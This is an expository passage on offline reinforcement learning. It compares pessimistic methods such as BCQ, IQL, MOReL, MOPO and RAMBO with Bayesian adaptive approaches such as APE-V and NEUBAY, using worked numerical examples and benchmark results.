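Ordinary Q-learning takes its maximum over every action in the next state, tried or not. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning, from the paper by Fujimoto and colleagues) and IQL (implicit Q-learning) in effect take the maximum over logged actions only:

r + γ · max over a′ logged in s′ of Q(s′, a′).

Ni and colleagues prove that if this update converges, the result solves a maximin problem over a set of environments. In every environment in the set, logged pairs have the same outcome frequencies as in the log. All other pairs lead to an absorbing state, and the environments differ only in the rewards for these pairs. On the 0-to-1 scale the worst reward is 0, so an unseen pair is worth 0. This set is a small part of M(K), but it includes M₀, the environment that is worst for every policy. With an unlimited log, maximin planning therefore chooses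 the same policies for either set.

When the log is finite, the set of environments that fit the log has no margin for sampling error, so an action recorded once, with a lucky outcome, can still rank above one recorded a thousand times with ordinary outcomes.

When states are continuous, hardly any state appears twice, so the maximum at each next state is usually taken over a single logged action. Applied literally, the update then just adds up the rewards of the logged run. Practical versions improve on the log by treating similar states alike. BCQ trains a network to propose actions that resemble the logged ones, and IQL estimates a value near the top of the range for actions logged in similar states. Which actions count as logged then depends on how the networks generalize, which the proof does not cover.

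### Halting and reward penalties

MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) and MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization, 2020) learn a model of the environment and plan inside it. Both train an *ensemble*, several neural networks fitted to the same log, to judge where the model is unreliable.

In MOReL, if the networks disagree about a state-action pair by more than a threshold, that pair leads to an absorbing state with a large penalty. The method guards against every environment that matches the model where the networks agree, whatever happens elsewhere. This is like M(K), except that agreement between networks replaces coverage by the log. If the networks agree about an unseen pair, MOReL offers no protection there. Ni and colleagues explain that MOReL can also simulate up to 500 steps despite a poor model, because a simulated run stops when it enters an unfamiliar region.

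MOPO lets the run continue but lowers the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the known action gives 0.5 per step with no uncertainty, while the model predicts 0.8 for the unseen action with u = 0.1. A MOReL planner with a threshold of 0.05 never takes the unseen action. A MOPO planner takes it if λ = 1, because 0.7 is more than 0.5, but not if λ = 4. The true reward could be 0 in either case.

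The penalized return is a valid lower bound if, at every state-action pair, the true reward plus the discounted value of the next state falls short of the model's prediction by at most λu. The environments that satisfy this condition form MOPO's implicit set. With λ = 1, the set in the example excludes every environment where the unseen action gives less than 0.7, although they all fit the log.

Ni and colleagues derive a similar penalty from *soft robustness*. Instead of confining nature to a set, they let it choose any transition probabilities but charge it α for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far these probabilities are from the true ones. If V is the value of the next state, the worst case at a pair is

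−α · ln E[e^(−V/α)] ≈ E[V] − Var[V]/(2α),

with the average and variance taken under the true transitions. In the earlier example, where an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 7.2 and the variance 9.76. With α = 10, the approximation gives 6.71 and the exact formula 6.69. A smaller α makes deviations cheaper for nature and the penalty larger.

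This derivation explains the penalty's form better than it justifies its size. The formula uses the true transitions, which nobody knows at unseen pairs. Its variance also measures the randomness of outcomes rather than the lack of data, so a drug with a perfectly predictable effect would have no penalty even if no patient had ever received it. Ni and colleagues therefore treat the variance across an ensemble as a practical substitute, since it also includes uncertainty from lack of data. The textbook says MOPO typically penalizes uncertainty from lack of data, but Ni and colleagues describe the original penalty as based on randomness.

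*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) presents a method that deliberately penalizes both uncertainty from gaps in the log and randomness in outcomes. It draws several next states from an ensemble of networks and gives more weight to the bad ones. In a one-decision example, the method plans for the worst 10% of outcomes, so it chooses a logged action with steady results over one with a higher average. A hospital might want that choice, but the reason for it is unrelated to gaps in the log. The method can't guard against an outcome to which every network assigns negligible probability.

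### What ensemble disagreement measures

To compute disagreement, a programmer trains N networks on the same log from different random starting weights. Each network predicts an average next state and reward for a given pair. Ni and colleagues use the standard deviation of these predictions,

U(s, a) = standard deviation of μ₁(s, a), …, μ_N(s, a).

Training pushes all N predictions towards the same observed average at a state-action pair with many records. The log has no outcome to correct the predictions at an unseen pair, so they depend on the starting weights, the architecture, the length of training and what the networks learned from other pairs.

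The architecture of an ensemble's models can greatly affect how much they disagree. If every member is the linear formula from the previous section's treatment example, they all predict 0.9 for the untried combination of fluids and a vasopressor. Their disagreement is 0, so neither MOReL nor MOPO would discourage the combination, even if its true reward is 0. More flexible networks trained on the same log might disagree widely about that treatment.

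Disagreement is often lower where the log has more data. Ni and colleagues found that it was low at pairs that appear often in the log and high at rare ones. In their slot-machine example, a sufficiently large penalty always kept the planner on the logged arm. But they also added layer normalization, a rescaling step inside each network, to keep predictions from growing too large. A change like this can alter the disagreement at unseen pairs even if the log stays the same.

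*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a direct test. Models trained on one dataset predicted transitions in other datasets, which different policies had collected in the same environment. The paper measures how well each uncertainty penalty correlated with the squared error in the predicted next state, using both the ranks and the actual values.

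Such a test can show whether a penalty picks out the least accurate predictions, but a high rank correlation does not mean the penalty is large enough. If every error were ten times its penalty, the ranks would match perfectly and the planner would still overestimate its return. The test data also come from policies that were not optimized in the model. A planner that maximizes return inside the model tends to find state-action pairs where the predictions are too favorable, so the paper adds a second test on data from policies that exploit the model's errors in this way.

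Even a perfect estimate of model error would not prevent every overestimate. Sims and co-workers identified one reason in 2024, which Ni and colleagues describe as the "edge-of-reach" problem. MOPO usually simulates only one to five steps and then adds an estimated value for the state where it stops. Updates never start from some of these final states, so their values are never corrected. If the true transitions replaced the model, there would be no model error and no penalty, yet the values could still be far too high. A penalty may therefore help partly by suppressing this problem rather than by guarding against wrong models.

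### A model trained as an adversary

In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) consider uncertainty estimates unreliable for neural networks. Their method, RAMBO, therefore avoids these estimates and trains the model to lower the policy's return.

They start from Uehara and Sun's maximin problem, with a limit ξ on the model's squared total-variation distance from the best fit, averaged over the log. Unseen pairs do not count towards this average, so in theory the adversary can do anything there. It also has considerable freedom at rare pairs. In the sepsis log, a pair with 300 records makes up about 0.09% of the data. If ξ is 0.001, the adversary can replace every outcome at that pair and still satisfy the constraint, as long as it fits the rest closely.

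Minimizing over this set directly is too hard, so Rigter and colleagues replace the constraint with a loss function for the model:

λ · (return of the policy in the model) − average log-likelihood of the logged outcomes.

The first term rewards the model for making the policy do badly, and the second for fitting the log. Training then goes as follows:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven networks to the log and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions.
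2. Start from logged states and simulate the current policy for two or five steps in the model.
3. Update the policy and its value estimates 1,000 times, drawing half the data from the log and half from the simulations.
4. Update the model 1,000 times to reduce the loss above.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 2,000 rounds.

In step 4, the program compares the value of each simulated outcome with the average value it expects at that state-action pair. Suppose the model gives equal probability to two next states worth 10 and 2, for an average of 6. The update makes the state worth 10 less likely and the one worth 2 more likely. The likelihood term counteracts this change at logged pairs but has no direct effect at unseen pairs.

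### What limits the adversary

If the adversary could choose outcomes separately at each pair, the value of λ would not matter at unseen pairs. Outcomes there affect only the first term of the loss, so for any λ above 0 the loss is lowest at the worst outcome the model can represent. Yet Rigter and colleagues, who generally used 0.0003, found that λ was one of the two settings that mattered most. When λ was too small, the model changed too slowly for the adversary to have any effect, and when it was too large, training could become unstable and the value estimates extremely negative. The strength of the adversary therefore depends on how far training moves the model.

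The starting point matters for the same reason. In one example, every logged action lies between −0.3 and 0.3, but the fitted model predicts the best result for an action near 1. At first the planner overvalues this action, as ordinary Q-learning would. After 15 rounds, the adversary has lowered the action's estimated value enough for the planner to choose 0.3, the best logged action. This example uses λ = 0.03, though, which is a hundred times the usual setting.

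Introducing pessimism gradually can help the search for a policy. Rigter and colleagues compared RAMBO with COMBO, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions from the beginning, on a one-decision problem with four separate groups of logged actions. The best group has an average reward of 1.5. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO averaged 1.41, because COMBO sometimes got stuck at a group with a lower average reward.

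The network also limits which environments the adversary can construct. All pairs share the same weights, so making an unseen drug look lethal can worsen the fit for logged drugs. Each network predicts a bell-shaped distribution of outcomes, which can't represent an even chance of full recovery and sudden death. The updates use only pairs that the current policy reaches within a few simulated steps, so a pair that the policy has not yet tried may still have its original, overly favorable prediction.

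The guarantee of Uehara and Sun does not hold under these limits, because it relies on each policy's lowest return over the set. RAMBO finds a lower return than the fitted model predicts, but it may stop before reaching the lowest. Suppose the known action gives 0.5 per step, the fitted model predicts 0.9 for an unseen action, and training lowers that to 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the planner takes the unseen action for a predicted return of 6, but the true return could be 0. RAMBO also never sets ξ, so nothing checks that its models stay within the theorem's set. The theorem applies to an exact solution of the maximin problem, and the only evidence for the algorithm is experimental.

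### RAMBO with and without the adversary

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, using three simulated robots with four datasets each. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert. The table shows some of the results with five-step simulations, comparing λ = 0.0003 with λ = 0 and keeping everything else the same. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data are everything recorded while training it. Each score is an average of five runs.

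| Robot and dataset | With the adversary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 92.8 | 47.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 93.5 | 36.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| Walker2D, medium | 76.8 | 86.9 |
| Walker2D, replay | 62.1 | 85.0 |

The adversary greatly raised scores for the one-legged hopper, made little difference for the cheetah and lowered scores for the walker. Over all 12 datasets, RAMBO's total was 826.2, compared with 694.4 when the adversary was removed and the simulation length kept the same. But the higher total uses the best of three settings for each dataset, and on four of the 12 the best setting had λ = 0, which means those scores were achieved without an adversary.

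Choosing the best setting also required testing the policies in the real simulator, which an offline planner cannot do. Rigter and colleagues therefore tried a rule that needs only the log and selects the setting with the lowest and steadiest value estimates. In fresh runs, this rule gave a total of 785.5, still well above the total without an adversary.

Even without its adversary, RAMBO scored far higher than MOPO. In the same comparison, MOPO had a total of 413.4 and MOReL had 773.0. The comparison with MOPO is rough because its scores came from another group's experiments, but it suggests that implementation details can matter as much as the form of pessimism.

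None of these model-based methods scored well on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. RAMBO scored 67.0 out of 600 with the adversary and 45.8 without it. MOPO and MOReL scored 0, and IQL scored 378.0. AntMaze has more than 50 state and action dimensions, compared with about 20 for the other robots. Rigter suggests that the adversary may be too slow to make the model pessimistic over such a large space, so the policy may enter regions the data doesn't cover. He had not checked the robot's paths for this.

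### Where the methods stand in 2026

Later work has kept the general approach but replaced many of its parts. Ni and colleagues list successors to MOPO that estimate uncertainty from inconsistent value updates, from the rarity of a state-action pair or, in the 2025 method SUMO, from the pair's distance to the nearest records. LEQ, also from 2025, has no uncertainty penalty and instead learns a deliberately low estimate of the value. Each choice implies a different set of environments, even when the log is the same.

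Long simulations have also become practical. ADM-v2, from 2026, simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps with an uncertainty penalty and performs strongly on the usual benchmarks. In its experiments, long simulations helped most when the penalty was strong, and simulating too far with a light penalty could make the policy worse.

Ni and colleagues compared methods on 33 datasets from the D4RL and NeoRL collections. The leading pessimistic methods remained competitive, but a method that averages over models did about as well overall, so pessimism is no longer clearly necessary for good benchmark results. In an earlier experiment, an optimistic version of MOPO did well on one dataset of random movements and worse on the other tasks. How much pessimism helps seems to depend heavily on the data.

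### Good behavior from the wrong rewards

High benchmark scores may also be weaker evidence about planning than they seem. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in the log with three kinds of wrong reward: all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then trained ATAC, the actor-critic method described earlier, on the hopper datasets.

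The resulting policies often did much better than both the logging policy and a policy trained to copy it, and sometimes beat the policy trained with the true rewards. They also kept the hopper upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards favored staying upright. Li and colleagues found similar effects with five algorithms, including IQL, on dozens of datasets from two benchmark collections.

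Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. Suppose every logged reward is 0 but the planner assumes −1 per step after leaving the data. The pessimistic return of a policy is then

−E[γ^τ]/(1−γ),

where τ is the exit time. The planner maximizes this by leaving the data as late as possible. With γ = 0.99, an exit at step 100 costs 36.6 and an exit at step 500 only 0.66. If records stop when the hopper falls and the planner treats the end of a record as an exit, avoiding an exit means staying upright. (On the 0-to-1 scale, with 0 after the exit, all policies would tie. The effect requires leaving the data to count as worse than the logged rewards.)

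Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing a key and lava. Logged episodes that touched the lava stopped early, while the others continued until the time limit. A policy that copied the log failed, but the pessimistic method of Jin and colleagues reached the key under all three sets of wrong rewards because the longest records ended there.

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the reward it is given, subject to the constraint that it stay within the data. The proof covers MOReL, MOPO and ATAC, among others. It considers reward functions that agree on the data and differ outside it, the same kind of uncertainty that Ni and colleagues find in BCQ and IQL. The algorithm will find a good policy even with the wrong rewards if every policy that satisfies the constraint and does well by those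 rewards also does well by the true ones.

This makes the benchmark results above harder to interpret. A high score on the hopper might come from good planning against a worst case, or from data with few long runs in which the robot falls. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm with wrong rewards to see how much of its score depends on the true ones. They also warn that more varied data can make a planner more sensitive to errors in the reward, because more policies then stay within the data.

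The same tendency can do harm when the data have a different bias. Hospital records end both when patients die and when they recover and go home. If a programmer treated both endings as leaving the data, a pessimistic planner would favor treatments that keep patients in intensive care.

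## Should a planner average over the environments instead?

A maximin planner judges each policy by its worst environment, however unlikely that environment is. A Bayesian planner gives every environment a probability and judges a policy by its average return,

J_Bayes(π) = average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | log).

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that offline reinforcement learning should maximize the average return over environments, with each environment M weighted by its posterior probability, P(M | log).

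In the one-state example, if u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the unseen action is worth 0.5 per step on average, the same as the known action. Every fixed mixture of the two therefore has the same average score. With these beliefs, averaging helps only if the policy can react to what happens after deployment.

### Trying an unseen action once

Suppose the policy runs for 100 rounds without discounting. The known action gives 0.5 per round, and the unseen action gives a fixed u, so one try reveals it. A policy with memory can take the unseen action in the first round and then repeat whichever action is better. The better of u and 0.5 averages 0.625, so the average total is

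0.5 + 99 × 0.625 = 62.4.

The trial's worst total is 49.5, when u = 0. Never trying always gives 50, so the trial risks half a point for an average gain of 12.4. Maximin planning still rules it out because 49.5 is less than 50. But the trial reduces the largest regret from 50 to 0.5, whereas the best fixed mixture only reduces it to 25.

The gain depends on how good the known action is:

| Known action, per round | Never trying | Trying once, average | Trying once, worst |
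|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 50.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 62.4 | 49.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

If the known action is again worth 0.5, but taking the unseen action also ends all later reward when u is below 0.1, the average total falls to 57.4 and the worst total to 0. Each percentage point of this risk lowers the average by 0.495, because ruin loses 99 rounds worth 0.5 each. If we raise the cutoff, trying the unseen action still has a higher average than staying with the known one until the chance of ruin reaches 25%. More rounds don't change this threshold, since the gain from a better action and the loss from ruin grow in the same proportion.

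One try is enough here only because the reward never varies. If each round is a patient who either recovers or doesn't, one outcome is little evidence of the recovery rate. A hospital with the same uniform belief and no risk of ruin could give the new drug to nine patients and then give the other 91 whichever drug looks better. On average, 60.3 patients would recover, or 45.5 if the new drug cures nobody.

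### Why the best policy needs a memory

When the environment is known, the present state contains everything a policy needs to choose its next action. Under the Bayesian objective, the policy also needs earlier outcomes as evidence about which environment it is in.

Ghosh and colleagues express this as a *partially observable* MDP, in which the policy sees only part of the state. The full state is the pair (s, M). At the start of an episode, nature draws M from the posterior and then keeps it fixed, while the policy sees s but not M. A policy's expected return in this construction is exactly J_Bayes. After a history h of states, actions and rewards since deployment, the belief becomes

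P(M | log, h) ∝ P(M | log) · P(h | M).

Ghosh and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state and this belief. The method is still offline because the planner can work out the response to every possible history before deployment. After deployment, the agent updates only its belief, not the rule for acting on it.

They also prove that a policy without memory can do far worse. One example is a corridor with positions numbered from −n to n and an exit at one of the two ends. The policy starts in the middle, moves one position left or right at a time, and loses 1 per step until it finds the exit. The log contains no visits to either end, so a planner with no prior preference assigns each a probability of 1/2 of having the exit. A policy with memory can walk n steps to the right and, if it finds no exit, 2n steps to the left. It needs either n or 3n steps,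 so its average return is −2n.

A memoryless policy has the same action probabilities every time it visits a position. If it always moves right, it never finds an exit on the left. To be sure of reaching both ends, it must sometimes move left and sometimes move right at every position in between, so it wanders back and forth. Ghosh and colleagues show that its average return is no better than about −n²/2. For n = 100, it therefore needs at least about 5,000 steps on average, compared with 200 for the policy with memory. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every position between the ends takes 30,000 steps.

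The gap grows without limit as the corridor gets longer. In this sense any memoryless policy, including a pessimistic one, can be arbitrarily bad by the Bayesian measure. (V_max does not limit the loss here because the steps are not discounted.)

The proof supports using memory at least as much as it supports averaging. The policy with memory never needs more than 3n steps, so in a long corridor even its worst case beats every memoryless policy's average. A maximin planner that could use memory and knew there was exactly one exit would also walk to one end and then the other. It could not rely on this plan across all of M(K), because some compatible environments have no exit.

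### Approximating the belief

Planners can't calculate the best adaptive policy exactly in large problems. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) calls an exact posterior over high-dimensional dynamics intractable. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), researchers used to maintain distributions over a network's weights, but existing methods approximate the posterior over transitions directly.

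Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, uses a small set of value functions in place of models. The functions start with equal weights. After every real step, the program compares each function's prediction with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and multiplies that function's weight by e^(−error²). If two functions have errors of 0 and 2, their weights change from 50% each to 98% and 2%. The policy receives these weights along with the state, and it trains on many weightings so that it can respond to whichever one arises.

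In one test, the policy has to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked, and a picture indicates which door is open. A memoryless policy that misclassifies the picture pushes at the same locked door until time runs out. APE-V tries another door. It often escaped even when only one of its five value functions had classified the picture correctly. A pessimistic version tended to get stuck before trying any door. If one function rated going right highest and another rated going up highest, each move scored badly under one of them, so staying put had the best pessimistic score.

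The gains were smaller elsewhere. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a pessimistic version. After 1,000 mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on the D4RL robot tasks relatively minor, and suggest that those datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses to choose between.

### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues designed NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", to train an adaptive policy without penalizing unfamiliar actions. They first tested the idea on the two slot-machine arms described earlier, where a heavily penalized policy always plays the logged arm. Over 100 rounds, the Bayesian policy briefly tried the other arm and then settled on the better one. It earned slightly less than the penalized policy when the other arm was worse, and much more when that arm was better.

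For larger problems, NEUBAY trains 100 networks on the log. Each simulated run uses one network from start to finish, so the policy can infer from the outcomes which network is producing them. The policy is a recurrent network, which can carry information through a whole episode.

Without a penalty, the old problem of overestimated values returns, and NEUBAY controls it with long simulations. After H simulated steps, the target for a value estimate is

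r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H · Q(final state, next action),

where the r̂ are simulated rewards. The final term is the one most likely to be too high. With γ = 0.99, it has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.007 after 500.

Errors in the model also accumulate over a long run, so NEUBAY ends a run when the networks disagree more than they do at any pair in the log. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter limit, which 10% of the logged pairs exceed, the average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 and the value estimates became far too high.

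The stopping rule also limits what the method averages over. When a run reaches a state-action pair where the networks disagree strongly, an estimated value replaces the rest of the run. Training therefore covers little of what follows the least familiar actions, even though the Bayesian objective includes those consequences.

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and on 3 of these the lead was statistically significant. Its average was below that of the best pessimistic model-based method in every group:

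| Group of datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues also sorted the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. On one of those 15, the hopper "medium" data, NEUBAY scored 54.2, and 105.8 after Ni and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty. But no single penalty worked everywhere, and penalties made the results worse in AntMaze.

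It is less clear how much the policy's memory contributed. Removing memory lowered the score on D4RL locomotion from 80.1 to 75.8 but raised it slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8. In the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, memory raised the average from 1.3 to 43.2. As in the RAMBO experiments, Ni and colleagues chose some settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true simulator.

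They also prove that averaging can beat maximin for some logs, using a weaker measure of coverage. This measure is the models' average squared error where the policy goes, divided by their average squared error on the data, with both averages taken over the posterior. Suppose one model has 95% of the probability and a squared error of 0.01 everywhere. The other has the remaining 5%, with no error on the data but a squared error of 1 where the policy goes. The second model alone would give an infinite ratio, but the averages give 0.0595/0.0095, or about 6. This ratio is finite only because the first model is slightly wrong about the data. A longer log would rule that model out, and the ratio would then grow without limit. The weaker measure therefore helps with short logs but doesn't solve the problem of unseen pairs.

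### The case for adaptive policies

In their September 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so. Such a policy needs a memory, and it must sometimes try uncertain actions and switch to others when those fail. It can improve through memory alone, through planning during use, or through further training.

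Some people think caution should come first, because value estimates for unseen actions are unreliable and mistakes can be dangerous. Those who favor averaging reply that long simulations can also control overestimation, and that an adaptive policy can still be moderately cautious. NEUBAY's results only partly support the claim about long simulations, since cautious methods still did better on most of the narrow datasets.

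Others would leave adaptation to later online training, which Ni and colleagues accept where interaction is plentiful. When it is scarce, a policy that rarely takes a promising action may not learn about it in time. For example, a policy that takes an action once in 10,000 steps will try it about once in ten 1,000-step episodes. Some also argue that existing methods already adapt, because many use past observations or plan during use. Ni and colleagues reply that these methods mostly recombine logged behavior and are not designed to test anything new.

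The argument depends on the policy having a chance to learn and then use what it learned. In the sepsis problem, a hospital can treat a patient's first day only once, and much of what it learned from an untried drug would help later patients. The policy's memory would therefore have to extend across patients. Ni and colleagues propose benchmarks that add up returns over several episodes in the same environment, which would reward this kind of learning. They note that existing offline benchmarks rarely measure it.

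### Where do the probabilities come from?

The main objection to averaging is that the probabilities that matter most, those about unseen pairs, come entirely from the prior and not from the log. Suppose two doctors agree about every record, but the first puts the chance that an untried drug ends all reward at 10% and the second at 40%. In the 100-round example, trying the drug has an average return of 57.4 under the first doctor's beliefs and 42.6 under the second's, compared with 50 for never trying it. More records from the same logging policy would not settle their disagreement.

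In practice, the prior may be one that nobody chose deliberately, because it depends partly on the ensemble's architecture and starting weights. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* starts with equal probability on every candidate model, but that is also a choice, because adding a near-copy of one model would roughly double the weight of its predictions.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a driver whose log covers mostly main roads and a few side streets. An adaptive driver can try a side street and turn back if it is blocked. But they expect no improvement over a cautious driver if the log contains no side streets. The log in the 100-round example also has no record of one action, yet trying it is still worthwhile. The difference is that the uniform prior includes the possibility that the action is good, whereas a network trained only on main roads may not represent any useful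 hypothesis about side streets.

A Bayesian can reply that pessimism also assumes more than the log shows. Maximin plans in M₀, where every unseen pair gives zero reward forever, just as a planner certain that M₀ was the true environment would. But maximin's guarantee holds whenever the true environment is in the set, even if it isn't M₀. The Bayesian average has no comparable protection against a bad prior. I think this is the best reason to prefer maximin when a mistake can't be undone.

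Another reply is that information about unseen actions can come from related ones. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) uses a prior in which all actions share a hidden variable. Records of any action update the belief about this variable, and therefore the belief about actions with no records. For instance, if ten drugs of one class each cure about 60% of patients, an untried eleventh probably does too. This inference is reasonable, but the log can only show that the ten drugs resemble each other, so someone has to judge whether the eleventh belongs with them.

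Guo and colleagues argue that prior knowledge is easier to find about how an environment changes than about values. Transitions are often smooth, and models trained on related tasks can be a starting point. The position paper similarly suggests using large models pretrained on broad data about how environments behave. But Guo and colleagues concede that a good prior is hard to obtain for an arbitrary task and that an overconfident one can lead to risky behavior.

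Adaptation reduces the harm from some errors in the prior. In the 100-round example without ruin, a planner who tries the unseen action once loses at most 0.5, however wrong the uniform belief was. But this works only if the trial doesn't cause ruin and the prior gives the true environment some probability. An environment that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the planner observes. An ensemble of 100 networks has 100 hypotheses, and if all of them are wrong about a drug, reweighting them can't produce the right answer.

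### Between the average and the worst case

A planner can use the probabilities and still give more weight to bad environments. A *percentile objective* judges a policy by, say, its 20th-percentile return, the level its return falls below in 20% of environments. In the 100-round example with a 10% chance of ruin, trying the unseen action has a 20th-percentile return of 49.7, so the planner prefers the certain 50. It would make the same choice even if the best possible total were 1,000 instead of 100. Guo and colleagues criticize percentile objectives for this dependence on a single pessimistic environment.

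Their alternative, the *pessimism-modulated belief*, spreads the weight over many environments. At each simulated step, the program draws N possible transition distributions from the belief, ranks them by the value they lead to, and uses the k-th worst. If the next state's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the k-th worst of N draws averages 10k/(N + 1). Guo and colleagues used N = 10 and k = 2, which gives about 1.8, compared with 5 for the plain average and 0 for the worst case. Setting N = k = 1 gives the plain average. Raising N with k fixed moves towards the worst case, and raising both in proportion gives a percentile objective.

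With the same settings for every task, the method clearly beat earlier ones on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets. Its average score was 88.2, compared with 85.2 for the best earlier method, which was tuned for each task. The best degree of pessimism still varied by task. Changing k from 2 to 3 raised the score on the walker's medium data from 94.2 to 105.1 but lowered the hopper's from 106.8 to 90.8.

However, this method loses the benefit of learning during use. It draws new transition distributions at every step, so one outcome carries no information about the next, and the resulting policy gains nothing from memory. In the 100-round example, the method would assign no value to trying the unseen action once to learn how good it is.

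A *risk-averse adaptive policy* keeps the memory but changes how the planner combines the possible returns. The position paper says adaptive policies can be risk-averse, citing work by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes. One way is to average only the worst share α of cases, where α = 100% gives the plain average and an α near 0 approaches the worst case. In the 100-round example without the risk of ruin, a planner using this rule tries the unseen action if α is above 55%. With a 10% chance of ruin, α has to be above 82%.
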